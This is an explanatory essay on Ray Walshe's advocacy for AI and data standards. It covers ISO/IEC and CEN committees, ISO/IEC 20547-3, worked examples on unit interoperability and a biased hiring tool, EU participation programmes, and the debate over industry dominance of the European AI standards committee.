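# Ray Walshe on technical standards as the foundation of trustworthy AI

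## Walshe's work and his 2022 lecture on AI, data governance and standards

Technical standards are published agreements on how to do something, such as how large to make a bank card or how one computer should label a measurement so that another can read it. Committees now write them for artificial intelligence (AI) too, and Ray Walshe, an assistant professor at Dublin City University in Ireland, takes part in this work. He argues that standards let people rely on AI systems, and that more kinds of people should help write them. Most of his public record consists of slides, short quotations and texts he signed with others. The fullest statement in his own name is the slide deck from a 2022 lecture.

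### Career

Walshe worked in the software industry before he turned to standards. He was an engineer, consultant and project manager for LM Ericsson, Software and Systems Engineering Limited and Siemens, according to Dublin City University's 2021 *Ray Walshe Biography*. He joined the university's School of Computing in 1995 and has taught AI, data governance and the Internet of Things there.

In 2019 the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, made Walshe its lead on AI in a European policy committee. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, added him to its network of AI experts in 2020; OECD's *Ray Walshe* now lists him as a former participant. In 2021 he joined the strategic advisory board of JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. By then he was also director of the EU Observatory for ICT Standards (EUOS), an online platform that collects and surveys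 standards for information and communication technology. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that pays European experts to take part in standards work, launched the observatory in 2021, and a survey of AI standards was among its first products. Walshe still used the director's title on his 2022 slides. StandICT.eu gives his university the lead role for the observatory in the project's next edition, which began in January 2023. Harshvardhan Pandit chairs that edition's advisory group, as Walshe did in the previous one.

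His most substantial standards writing is ISO/IEC 20547-3, a reference architecture for big data published in March 2020. *Ray Walshe*, a conference profile updated to 2023, lists him as its lead editor and as editor of three companion documents. It also lists him as convenor of an international working group on IT governance and vice-president of the European Academy for Standardisation. The editor of a standard maintains the draft and writes into it what the committee has agreed, so he has less freedom than the word "editor" suggests.

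### How a committee agrees on a standard

Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, gives the official definition in *standard* (2013). A standard is a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Following it is normally voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

Two of the best-known recognised bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. For information technology, the two organisations run a joint committee, JTC 1, which dates from 1987. It had produced some 3,600 standards with the help of about 4,500 experts, according to the *Annual Report 2024* of the National Standards Authority of Ireland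 (NSAI). The report also illustrates fairly well how a small country takes part.

NSAI keeps a national "mirror" committee for each international committee that interests it. The Irish mirror committee for AI had 46 members in 2024, more than any other in NSAI's information technology group. A country can join an international committee as an observer or as a participating member, and participating members must vote on drafts. NSAI backs up its experts with a default voting policy so that no ballot goes unanswered. This is sensible, but it suggests that a country's vote may not always reflect a debate within that country.

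Under ISO/IEC working procedures, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", so a committee cannot settle a standard by vote alone. It has to answer any delegation that raises a serious objection. This slows the work, but it also gives people who did not take part a reason to accept the standard, because someone with similar interests may have had the chance to object. How strong that reason is depends on who sat in the delegations.

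Two committees matter for AI. SC 42, the JTC 1 subcommittee for AI and big data, has delegations from around the world. JTC 21 is run jointly by CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies. Some of its work responds to a European Commission request for harmonised standards to support the EU's AI Act. The two committees' work overlaps a good deal. NSAI notes that many of JTC 21's standards are adopted from JTC 1 texts, and in Ireland a single group of experts mirrors both committees. Walshe has written for SC 42 and advised JTC 21.

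### The argument of the lecture

Walshe (2022) begins *AI and Data Governance and Standards* with data, which he calls "the Oxygen that is fuelling AI" and much else, including cloud services and smart cities. He classes AI as a horizontal technology, meaning one that combines with many other technologies and is used in many sectors, including health, farming, manufacturing and finance. The slides do not spell out what this implies for data. If the same methods are to learn from a hospital's records and a factory's, and each organisation records data differently, someone has to make the records compatible.

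On his slide, Walshe defines a standard as "an agreed way of doing something" and glosses this as "best practice by consensus". Compared with the official definition, this keeps the agreement but leaves out the recognised body, and it adds the claim that what is agreed is best practice. Consensus shows that the parties have dealt with each other's serious objections, not that they found the best practice available, since delegations can converge on a version simply because nobody objects to it. The official definition is more careful, with only a note recommending that standards be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience.

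He then describes the development of standards for AI and big data as "interoperability by consensus". Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange data and use it with the same meaning. He says that when producers build standards into their products and services, citizens get "confidence, quality and trust".

Walshe had used this formula before. His 2020 *Introduction to the Special Issue on: Big Data/AI Standardization*, written for the Journal of ICT Standardization, ended the sentence with "confidence is what our customers get out". *AI and Big Data Standardization* (Walshe, Casey and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote for the same issue, closed with nearly the same line, but with "people" in place of customers. The 2022 lecture changed people to citizens and added quality and trust to confidence. A customer who lacks confidence in a product can buy another, but a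 citizen may have to live with the output of an AI system that a hospital or a welfare office chose for her. She needs some assurance that the system deserves her trust. The formula was made for customers, and the lecture applies it to citizens without further argument.

The formula also comes without evidence. Near the start of their 2020 paper on how standards and new technologies might serve the United Nations' development goals, Walshe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet carried out a comprehensive empirical study of what standardising emerging technologies achieves. They instead offer use cases, many of them examples of what AI can do for farming or water supply, and list relevant standards alongside. The cases make the link between standards and public benefit plausible but do not measure it. Walshe put the point more modestly at a conference that same year. ISO/IEC JTC 1's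 *How standards for ICT help achieve the UN SDGs* quotes him there as calling international standards "one way" for businesses to secure quality and interoperability.

The last part of the lecture covers data governance, which means deciding who may use which data, for what purpose, and who is responsible for the data's condition. Walshe calls it "inextricably linked to Data Standardization", and on the same slide he writes "Standardization = Interoperability". He describes data from machines, patients and fields alike as "just DATA".

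A data governance policy can work across organisations only if they share a way of describing their data. Suppose a group of clinics agrees to let researchers see blood results but not names. The rule works across all of them only if every clinic labels the name field in a form that the others' software recognises. Standards depend less on governance, since two firms can exchange correctly formatted records that neither had any right to collect.

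The equals sign overstates the link between standards and interoperability. The 2020 paper cites standards on occupational safety and on preventing bribery, which have little to do with making computers exchange data. Systems can also interoperate without a standard if someone writes a converter for each pair. With ten systems, that means maintaining converters for up to 45 pairs, so a common format is preferable because it saves work, but interoperability does not require one.

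Walshe raised a further condition a year earlier, in a talk to the Society for Standards Professionals. Several bodies write standards for the same technologies, and consensus produces interoperability only if they reach one agreement rather than several incompatible ones. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Supporting international standards development through collaboration* quotes him as saying, "To avoid silos the key is collaboration and not duplication". He wanted to bring existing experts together rather than set up new working groups. The same concern appears in NSAI's 2024 report, where the chairperson warns that a more national and regional political mood could multiply competing standards.

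### Data spaces, Gaia-X and the Data Governance Act

In the lecture, Walshe applies the argument to European plans for sharing data. He describes a data space as a relationship between partners who all apply the same standards and rules to storing and sharing data. Each partner keeps its data at the source, not in a central store, and releases them only when another partner needs them. The exchange depends on semantic interoperability, meaning that both sides attach the same meaning to the same term. One provider can belong to several data spaces at once.

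Gaia-X is a European initiative to build the infrastructure for this. Walshe's slides describe it as a network of many cloud providers that run their own platforms but follow a common Gaia-X standard. Companies and citizens are supposed to decide where their data is stored and keep control of it, which the slides call data sovereignty. An association, national hubs and an open community carry out the project.

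Data spaces are the best case for Walshe's view, because the standard does a job that would otherwise fall to a central operator. A company that held all the data could impose one format, but when nobody holds all of it, the participants have to agree on one. Yet the slides define a data space as a relationship between "trusted partners", which makes trust a condition of entry that the common rules then help to maintain. In the formula, by contrast, standards produce the trust. A common format lets a hospital read what a drug company sends, but whether to let the company in depends on its conduct and on what happens if it breaks the rules.

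The Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law, was meant to supply some of the missing rules. Walshe picks out the passages that mention standards. One calls for technical and legal standards for moving data between two processing environments, so that partners can organise a data space without an intermediary. Another calls for data sharing to fit with international or European data standards. The Act also sets up a European Data Innovation Board, an expert group whose tasks include advising the Commission on which standards several sectors need in common and helping prepare requests for them.

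These passages support his main point that the legislators thought they could not govern data sharing without data standards. But one of his extracts, on consent to research "in keeping with recognised ethical standards", uses the word to mean norms of good conduct rather than data formats. Putting the two kinds of standard on one slide makes the link between governance and standardisation look closer than it is. His slide on data intermediaries, which the Act regulates, has the same effect. It lists possible intermediaries, from a person with a power of attorney to a robot, a program or a blockchain, but does not address who is liable when the intermediary is a program, which is a matter for law rather than technical standards.

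The Act led to standards work. According to NSAI, Irish experts were working in 2024 on Commission requests for standards on a "trusted data framework" under this law and the later Data Act.

### What a reference architecture does

Walshe's own standard, ISO/IEC 20547-3, is an example of such an agreement. It is a reference architecture, which ISO/IEC (2020) define as an authoritative source of information that "guides and constrains" the design of particular systems. Its main purpose is to give people who build, buy or inspect large data systems a common set of terms for the parts of those systems. It does not describe an actual system, favour a vendor or prescribe a solution.

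It does so from two sides. The user view sorts the people and organisations involved into five roles:

| Role in ISO/IEC 20547-3 | Possible holder in a hospital project |
|---|---|
| Big data provider | The hospital whose laboratory produces the results |
| Big data application provider | The firm that collects, prepares and analyses them |
| Big data framework provider | The company that rents out storage and computing |
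| Big data service partner | A developer, or an auditor who checks the system |
| Big data consumer | The doctor or researcher who uses the output |

The hospital column is an illustration, not part of the standard. The functional view divides the technology into layers, from top to bottom: applications, processing, the platform, and physical and virtual resources. Security and privacy, management, and data governance apply to every layer.

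The common scheme has a modest benefit. A hospital comparing two suppliers can ask each of them which layer its product covers and who takes the auditor's role, and can see if one offer has nobody in that role. This gap would be harder to spot if each supplier drew its own diagram. But the scheme cannot make the hospital appoint a good auditor or act on what the auditor finds. It helps people analyse other standards, including those for interoperability, but does not itself make two databases compatible. ISO closed a review of the document in June 2025, according to the catalogue data for ISO/IEC 20547-3, and the first edition remains current.

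### From interoperability to trust: two hospitals

Consider how far an agreed format can carry an AI system towards deserving trust. Two hospitals want to pool their records to train a model that predicts diabetes. The first writes a patient's blood glucose as 5.5, the second writes 99. Both patients have the same level. The first hospital measures in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and the second in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams, so 5.5 mmol/L comes to 990 milligrams per litre, and a decilitre is a tenth of a litre:

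5.5 × 180 ÷ 10 = 99 mg/dL

If the hospitals merge their tables without the units, half the patients in the model's data will seem to have eighteen times as much sugar in their blood as the other half. If the second hospital runs a large diabetes clinic, the model can learn to associate large numbers with diabetes, score well on test data from the same two hospitals, and fail at a third.

A shared code for units prevents this. The sending system includes the unit with each value, and the receiving software converts it. The software also needs a code for the substance, because the factor of 18 applies only to glucose; cholesterol has a different one. With both codes, the data have the same meaning in both systems, which is interoperability in the full sense. Walshe is entirely right in this case, because the agreed codes remove an error that could have harmed patients, and they do so more reliably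 and with less effort than any modelling could.

Now suppose that many people in the district, most of them recent immigrants, go to a community clinic that sends its blood samples elsewhere, so they hardly appear in either hospital's records. The model may work badly for them because its data includes so few of them, even though every value in the pooled table is correct, every unit code is valid, and the conversion works. Checking the records won't reveal this problem, because it comes from the records that are missing. Someone has to think to compare the table with an outside figure, such as a census of the district.

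Standards can help with that too, up to a point. If both hospitals code age, sex and country of birth in the same way, an analyst can count the groups in minutes. The big data standard defines data quality as the "degree to which the characteristics of data satisfy stated and implied needs", so the same table may be good enough for billing and too poor for screening a whole population. But a person has to state the need, in this case that the model must work for everyone in the district, and give somebody the duty to check. This is data governance in the ordinary sense. The example therefore supports Walshe's claim that governance and standardisation belong together, but it counts against his equation of standardisation with interoperability, because the second fault remains even when interoperability is complete.

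It also distinguishes confidence from trustworthiness. A hospital manager who hears that the data meet an international standard will probably feel more confident. She should be more confident about the units, but meeting the standard doesn't justify more confidence in the model as a whole.

Other kinds of standard come closer to addressing the second fault. The 2020 paper describes work by the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, on a common way to evaluate AI for health, in which a system has to reach set levels of accuracy before clinics may use it. This tests what the model does, whereas a unit code covers only how the data are written. Even so, an average over all patients can hide a poor result for a few, and the test can reveal poor results for the missing group only if its own data include that group.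 Walshe and colleagues were less hopeful about bias than they were in the closing line of their paper. They quote the view, from an opinion piece on gender bias, that transparency and accountability for the data behind AI are critical, "but very difficult to govern or enforce".

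## The 2021 survey of AI standards and what each kind of standard does

In 2021, firms that wanted to use AI standards had trouble finding them, because committees, governments and industry groups around the world were each writing their own. StandICT.eu's *Landscape of AI Standards*, published that May, brought many of them together in one list. Lindsay Frost, a standardisation engineer at the electronics company NEC, edited it and signed the introduction. Kilian Gross, who headed an AI unit at the European Commission, wrote the foreword. Walshe was a series editor alongside Silvana Muscella, the coordinator of StandICT.eu, so other people wrote most of the text.

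### How the working group compiled the survey

In StandICT.eu's *The EU Observatory For ICT Standards WG-AI*, a post on the project's website, Walshe names himself, Frost and three people from Irish, Austrian and German standards organisations as members of the working group on AI. The group had already drafted a report on standards and AI risk for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Centre's staff later corrected many of the survey's entries, and a larger group of advisers and StandICT.eu-funded experts also helped.

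The group collected documents in an online database, and the survey is a snapshot of that database, more than a hundred pages long. The compilers copied or adapted titles and abstracts from public material, which made such a long list feasible but also led to mistakes. The first entry, a European roadmap by CEN and CENELEC, has an abstract about what "federal agencies" should do, which evidently belongs to an American plan. The compilers asked readers to report such errors and promised to correct them in the database.

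They sorted the documents into ten categories: analysis (roadmaps and political goals), fundamental documents (definitions, use cases and reference architectures), ethics (including bias and transparency), governance, data, security (including privacy and risk analysis), algorithms, protocols, life-cycle management (including testing and certification), and citizen (effects on society). The categories are only a broad guide. For example, a document on testing AI models from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, is listed under governance rather than life-cycle management. The list also includes policy papers from the European Parliament and the G20, which are not standards in the official sense.

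The compilers made "no attempt" to judge which documents were fitter for purpose and left that to a later gaps analysis. This was reasonable for a first list, because a fair ranking would have meant studying each document in use. But a small firm that finds several documents on bias still does not know which one to follow. AI Watch, a monitoring project at the Joint Research Centre, did part of this work when it mapped standards to the requirements of the proposed AI Act and analysed how suitable they were. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, then looked for IEEE documents that could meet the law's needs.

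In the foreword, Gross concedes that whether AI standardisation is mature is an open research question, but argues that the number of efforts under way gives a basis for more. The number of efforts is weak evidence of maturity, since it also rises when committees duplicate each other's work.

In the announcement by StandICT.eu (2021), Walshe describes the field as constantly changing and concludes that "regular standardization landscape research exercises like this AI Landscape Report are crucial". The growth in published standards since then supports his view. SC 42 had published six standards by the end of 2020, according to Lewis, Filip and Pandit in *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, and 45 by April 2026, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. When the survey came out, ISO and IEC had not yet published any of the standards in the hiring example below.

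StandICT.eu has done a similar survey for robotics, which offers an "updated overview" of standards in that field (StandICT.eu, 2024). Other projects make their own lists, such as the *Review of EU and international standards* (2026) from GuardAI, a project on AI in safety-critical devices. For AI in general, StandICT.eu's *Available Landscape & Gap Analysis* still offered the 2021 survey in July 2026.

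### The questions Frost left open

In the introduction, Frost asks where the standards are for several things that a law on AI would need. Some now exist, but a published document may be a full standard, a technical specification or a technical report. As Lewis and colleagues explain, a full international standard has to pass two stages of approval by national bodies. A technical specification needs only one, and the committee must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it after three years. A technical report sets no requirements and usually surveys existing knowledge of a subject.

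The table draws mainly on BSI's *ART/1*, the June 2026 work list of the British committee that mirrors SC 42 and JTC 21.

| Frost's question | Relevant ISO/IEC document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| How can one monitor reliability? | TS 25570, reliability assessment | Specification in drafting |
| How can one detect bias in training data? | TR 24027, bias in AI systems | Report, 2021 |
| How can one prove robustness? | TR 24029-1, overview; 24029-2, formal methods | Report, 2021; full standard, 2023 |
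| How can one test systems that change? | TS 42119-2, overview of testing; TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Specification, 2025; specification awaiting approval |

The standards are firmest on robustness, which engineers can check with formal methods. A formal method is a mathematical proof about a neural network that covers every input within a stated range, not just the inputs someone tested. For instance, an engineer might prove that a one-year change in an applicant's age can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. An engineer would learn little from such a proof about whether the network treats men and women alike.

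The other answers are weaker. The document on bias is a report, so a firm cannot breach it. The titles on testing cover AI systems in general and do not single out systems that keep changing, the difficult part of Frost's question. Frost also asked whether general methods of certification are possible or whether each application will need its own slow, expensive tests. Committees have since agreed on a general way to certify organisations that use AI, which is easier than certifying what their systems do.

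### Five standards and one hiring tool

Imagine a small firm that buys software to screen job applicants. Of 200 men who apply, the software selects 60 for interview, or 30%. Of 200 women it selects 36, or 18%. The ratio of the two rates is

0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6

If women had received interviews at the same rate as men, 24 more women would have had one. The firm's manager consults the standards to find out what to do.

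#### Terminology

The manager and the vendor need to mean the same things by the words they use. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic terms of AI. The first edition, from July 2022, is current and available free from ISO (2022). Voting on an amendment about generative AI closed in November 2025, according to ISO/IEC, and work on another amendment began in October 2025, according to DIN's German catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 22989 AMD 2*.

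The ISO/IEC (2025) draft on generative AI defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system". The distinction between model and system matters to the manager because the vendor's model gives each applicant a score, but the system may also include the application form and the cut-off score for an interview. The vendor can truthfully report that the model scores men and women equally accurately while the whole system still selects at a ratio of 0.6. Shared terms let the manager and the vendor see that they are talking about different things, though they still have to agree on who will fix the problem.

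*Future Standardisation Education* (Assunção, Blind and colleagues, 2023), which Walshe co-authored with 20 others, lists vague terminology among the key challenges in standardisation. It describes this kind of confusion in new fields, where groups use different terms for the same things and similar terms in different contexts. The list summarises a workshop, so Walshe co-signed the point rather than making it himself.

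#### Risk management

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on managing the risks of AI. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the identical European edition.

A manager who followed the guidance would write down the risk that the software turns away qualified women. She would note the likely causes, estimate how serious the harm is, choose a remedy and make someone responsible for it. She might have a recruiter reread a sample of the rejected applications. She would also need criteria for the risks the firm is willing to run, which the standard leaves largely up to the firm. ISO/IEC (2023) state that application of the guidance "can be customized to any organization and its context". This makes it useful to many kinds of organization, but it also means that the firm could set its limit at 0.5 and still follow the process.

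#### Data quality

The vendor trained the model on records of past hiring decisions, so the manager needs to know what is in them. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data for analytics and machine learning. Parts 1 to 4, all from 2024, deal with terms, measures, management requirements and processes. According to ISO (2024), Part 3 helps an organisation make its data "reliable, auditable and aligned with stakeholder expectations". Part 5 (ISO, 2025), published in February 2025, covers oversight by an organisation's governing body. A report on visualising data quality followed in 2026.

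Suppose that only 150 of the 1,000 people in the vendor's records are women, and that the work experience field is often blank for people who took a career break. Measuring the data's balance and completeness would reveal both faults. It is harder to catch the fault if managers used to reject women they should have hired, because the records describe those decisions accurately. A model that learns from these records will repeat the decisions, so someone has to judge whether it should learn from them.

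The manager should record the counts along with the ratio, because chance can produce a low ratio when few people apply. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied and the software had selected 15 men and 9 women, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. With 200 of each and the same selection rates, it would do so less than one time in a hundred.

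#### Transparency

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, or ordered list, of the kinds of information that people may need about an AI system. ISO (2025), which published the first edition in November 2025, says the standard covers what each item means and how it is relevant to different stakeholders. CEN published the European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the same month.

The manager could use the list to ask the vendor where the training records came from, which groups they leave out, and what the software is unsuitable for. A rejected applicant needs other information, such as whether software made the decision and whom she can ask to review it. The taxonomy helps everyone ask for the same items under the same names, but it does not oblige the vendor to supply them.

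Besides a common vocabulary, Assunção and colleagues recommend "imposing standards on transparency" for the components of AI, including training datasets, to make systems more predictable and easier to trust. Following a standard is normally voluntary, so a law or a customer's contract would have to require it. In the same passage, they recommend standards for a model's inputs and outputs, to focus attention on its outcomes instead of how it was built. A vendor could cite the second recommendation as a reason to keep its training data private. The manager needs both kinds of information, because the selection rates show the gap and the training records may explain it.

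#### Management systems and certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, duties and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. ISO lists risk assessment, accountability and continual improvement among its components. It became a European standard in 2026, and the Slovenian standards body is one of those that publish it (SIST, 2026). Because the standard sets requirements and not just guidance, an outsider can check whether a firm meets them.

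ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the outside bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to supplement the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. IEC (2025) classes this certification as third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks an organisation against stated requirements. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the market is new. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 began before these rules were published. techUK's *AI and Data Assurance and Standards with BSI* (2025), a trade association's account of a January 2025 event, mentions that the AI company Anthropic already had a certificate.

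An auditor at the small firm would ask who checks the selection rates, when that person last did so and what happened next. If the manager has seen the 0.6, judged it tolerable and recorded her reasons, the firm may well pass. The certificate covers how the firm manages its AI, so an applicant would be wrong to take it as proof that the software is fair. Speakers at the event techUK describes saw the flexibility of ISO/IEC 42001 as an advantage because it lets organisations follow their own preferences about risk, which benefits the firm here even though the women it turns away bear the risk.

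### Who decides whether 0.6 is acceptable

None of these standards sets a ratio below which the firm must stop using the software. A committee would struggle to agree on one, because a tolerable gap depends on the job, the applicants and the country's law. Public authorities have sometimes chosen a number. Since 1978 American regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the firm's ratio falls below that rule of thumb. Courts and voters can challenge a regulator's number, but a manager who sets her own may choose a lenient one because she has already paid for the software.

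Lewis and colleagues report that SC 42 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. They contrast it with quality, whose requirements stakeholders help define. Trustworthiness can depend on expectations that nobody has stated. This fits the hiring case, where the 200 women had no part in specifying the software but surely expected equal treatment. The standards help with verifying that expectations are met, because they lead the firm to count, record and explain, but they help less with deciding which expectations the firm must meet.

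Assunção and colleagues come close to addressing this problem when they recommend labelling any standard that involves UN human rights for additional review. A standard for hiring software would presumably qualify. They do not say who would do the review.

### The Adra-e observatory

*The EU Standardisation Booster* (Walshe, 2022), a set of conference slides, presented plans for Adra-e, a €4 million EU project to support a European partnership on AI, data and robotics. Adra-e was to build an online observatory of standards in these fields based on StandICT.eu's work, starting with European standards and adding international ones later. The observatory would have put Walshe's call for repeated surveys into practice.

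According to the slides, adopting standards "will improve the trustworthiness of EU industries and processes" and make civil society more willing to accept them. The slides read like a funding proposal, so this is best taken as the project's position, which Walshe presented. Like the formula in his lecture, the claim comes without evidence, and it implies that trustworthiness and acceptance rise together. In the hiring case, though, a certificate on the firm's website might reassure applicants while the ratio stayed at 0.6, and a firm that published the ratio and began correcting it might lose some of the applicants' goodwill.

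The project also aimed for its experts to influence an average of 50 standards documents and analyse 30% of new standards. CORDIS's *AI, Data and Robotics ecosystem*, the EU's summary of the project's final 18 months, gives no result for either target and does not mention an observatory. For the work package that was meant to build the observatory, the summary reports networking through monthly online meetings. It also reports forums, a roadmap for robotics and work on a trust label for AI.

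Rybacki (2025) wrote *Adra-e Sustainability Report* for Adra, the association that was to take over the project's results. He reports that the project had "adapted significantly" its main standards deliverables and changed their timetable, and that Adra would host the standards repository and the survey of the field on its website "once finalised". He submitted the report on 27 June 2025, three days before the project ended. By then, Adra's own plans for standards had shifted towards compliance advice for companies, first through consultancy and later through licensed templates and self-assessment tools.

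## Bringing small firms, academics and civil society into standards work

The women in the hiring example had no one to object to a draft standard on their behalf unless a union, an equality body or a sympathetic academic happened to sit on the committee. Taking part means months of meetings and drafts. A large company can treat this as a business expense, but a charity or a ten-person firm often cannot. Walshe has helped run several EU programmes meant to lower that cost.

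### What Walshe has said about participation

Walshe's own remarks are mostly about experts and how to train them. In the talk where he warned against silos, he also listed the applicants for StandICT.eu's grants, without calling for any of them to have a place in standards work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reported his list as "SMEs, microbusinesses, academia, SDOs, government and large business". SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises, which in the EU means firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and SDOs are standards bodies.

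Walshe said education is as important in standardisation "as in any other discipline". In July 2022 he became vice-president of the European Academy for Standardisation, which promotes research, education and publication in the field, according to ADAPT (2022), the research centre where he works.

In the January 2023 report on standardisation education that Walshe co-signed, Assunção and colleagues ask for more opportunities for industry, academics and "in particular startups/ SME participation" in standards bodies. They make this request in the context of blockchain and emerging technologies, and their model is a blockchain committee that invites start-ups from the area where it holds its plenary meeting. Their AI recommendations cover models, datasets and transparency, but not who should write the standards. They also list as a challenge the lack of a single "Get Started" space for newcomers,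 which they say scatters people and funding. They don't formally recommend creating one, though they evidently want it.

They worry mainly about a shortage of standards experts. Many experienced standards writers are retiring, student numbers are falling, and Europe needs a pool of professionals if it is to have a strong voice in international committees. They therefore want universities to count standards work towards promotion and to plan ten to fifteen years ahead. Another reason for wider participation is that someone needs to object on behalf of the people a standard affects. A grant scheme could serve either aim, but one meant to increase the number of European experts would fund different people from one meant to represent more of the affected groups.

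Walshe has said very little about civil society in his own name. His lecture and the Adra-e project text both give the public a passive role, as people who gain confidence in products or accept industry's processes. The best sign that he saw a larger role for civil society is the membership of the EUOS Academy, the observatory's expert group on education.

### What the programmes offered and what they delivered

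StandICT.eu offered about €3 million through ten open calls. Experts applied with proposals for work on particular standards, outside evaluators assessed the proposals, and the project paid the experts it selected, whom it called fellows. In the first call, cybersecurity, 5G and the Internet of Things together drew 46% of applications, and AI was one of several smaller topics. After six calls, Walshe listed AI among the four most popular topics and reported a consistent number of proposals from SMEs, the IT field and academia. The leading theme of the seventh call, in 2022, was AI, data and robotics.

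These figures reveal more about demand for the funding than about its results. The project published impact reports on its fellows, but in his lecture Walshe gave the number of funded applications for only one field, quantum technology, which had eleven, and he did not break the awards down by type of employer. Assunção and colleagues set out to showcase the fellows' achievements in AI and other fields, but for AI they offer recommendations and links without identifying which drafts the fellows changed. Funded experts did contribute to the 2021 survey of AI standards.

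One case suggests that the grants could reach influential people. Emilia Tantar has headed Luxembourg's delegation on AI, and in June 2021 she became convenor, or chair, of the JTC 21 working group on operational aspects. *Women in ICT standards* (Tantar, 2023) lists two forms of support for experts from SMEs, an individual StandICT.eu grant and free participation in standards work in Luxembourg. Her strategy is to engage actively in three or four relevant initiatives, which is realistic for a small firm but leaves nearly everything in the 2021 survey to others.

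HSbooster.eu had €2 million for the two years from April 2022, and Walshe chaired its external advisory group. A research project could apply for up to three months of free advice from a standards expert on which standards needed revising and how to get its results into them. HSbooster.eu planned 500 of these consultancies and a pool of 250 experts. Its budget allowed at most €4,000 for each consultancy, enough to direct a project to the right committee but not to fund someone's work on it for years.

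HSbooster.eu had recruited 57 experts by the end of July 2022, after about two months of looking. Recruitment had begun well, but this early count does not show whether the programme met its targets. Of the 57, 28% were women, and the average expert had 5.3 years' experience of standards work. The service was open only to current or finished projects from the EU's two main research programmes, Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe, so a patients' group without such a project could not use it.

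The EUOS Academy included civil society more directly. Its 15 members in 2022 included people from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the environmental coalition ECOS and ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work. The others came mainly from standards bodies, industry, universities and public authorities, and a standards director from HP chaired the group. The Academy's job was to collect and evaluate teaching material, create modules for students and promote the importance of standardisation "for business and Europe's competitiveness". The three groups therefore had a say in how newcomers learn about standards, though the Academy did not draft standards itself.

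When this edition of StandICT.eu ended, Muscella, Osimanti and colleagues (2023) set out the project's lessons in *Future Recommendations, Priorities and Considerations in ICT Standardisation in Europe*, a report Walshe did not co-write. They warn that the number of standards and working groups has grown so fast that, although adding experts "may temporarily help" and projects such as their own help to build bridges, "some fundamental paradigm shift" will soon be necessary. For SMEs, they suggest training, including for top managers, and they also suggest tax relief, since very few EU countries count standards work as research and development for tax purposes.

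Their views on representation are in tension. They warn that rules made without industry and social partners may fail for lack of support. But in a passage on national rivalry, they also write that the EU need not monitor "by whom or how a standard is proposed", only its impact on society. They compare this to genetics, where who makes a discovery matters less than how people use it. The comparison works for a data format, whose effects anyone can test, but less well for a standard that lets a firm set its own tolerable risk, because who makes that decision is part of the standard's effect.

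### Who sits on the European AI committee

Who takes part in standards work became a more pressing question once the EU decided to rely on standards for its AI Act. When the EU cites one of JTC 21's harmonised standards in its Official Journal, following that standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. In March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that this arrangement could leave fundamental rights unprotected. The institute thought that more civil society participation would bring in more viewpoints but was unlikely to supply the political and legal guidance the work required. It called its research inconclusive because it had only limited public information and feedback from a few experts.

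Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, later tried to count the committee's members and identified 143. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together making up 55%, according to Euronews (2025). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. These four companies had at least 13 members between them, about as many as all of civil society. Having several members also lets a company attend different meetings on the same day, which a charity with one member cannot do.

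Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) concludes that large technology companies are creating "permissive, light-weight standards" that could undermine the Act. The count supports the claim that these companies are numerous. Showing that they have made the standards permissive would require comparing successive drafts and tracing who proposed each change. The committee's confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from doing that, which also makes the charge hard to refute.

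The European Commission (2025) replied that ANEC, ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit were taking part, and that its own officials were following the work more closely than usual. A year later it gave a competing figure from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. It reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

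Both majorities could be correct. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count had described themselves as independent, company employees would have been 54 of 143, or 38%, and everyone else 62%. A consultant may be independent or working for a technology company, so the balance of the committee depends on who the clients are. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's list of members shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

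### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their clients, make the committee's minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

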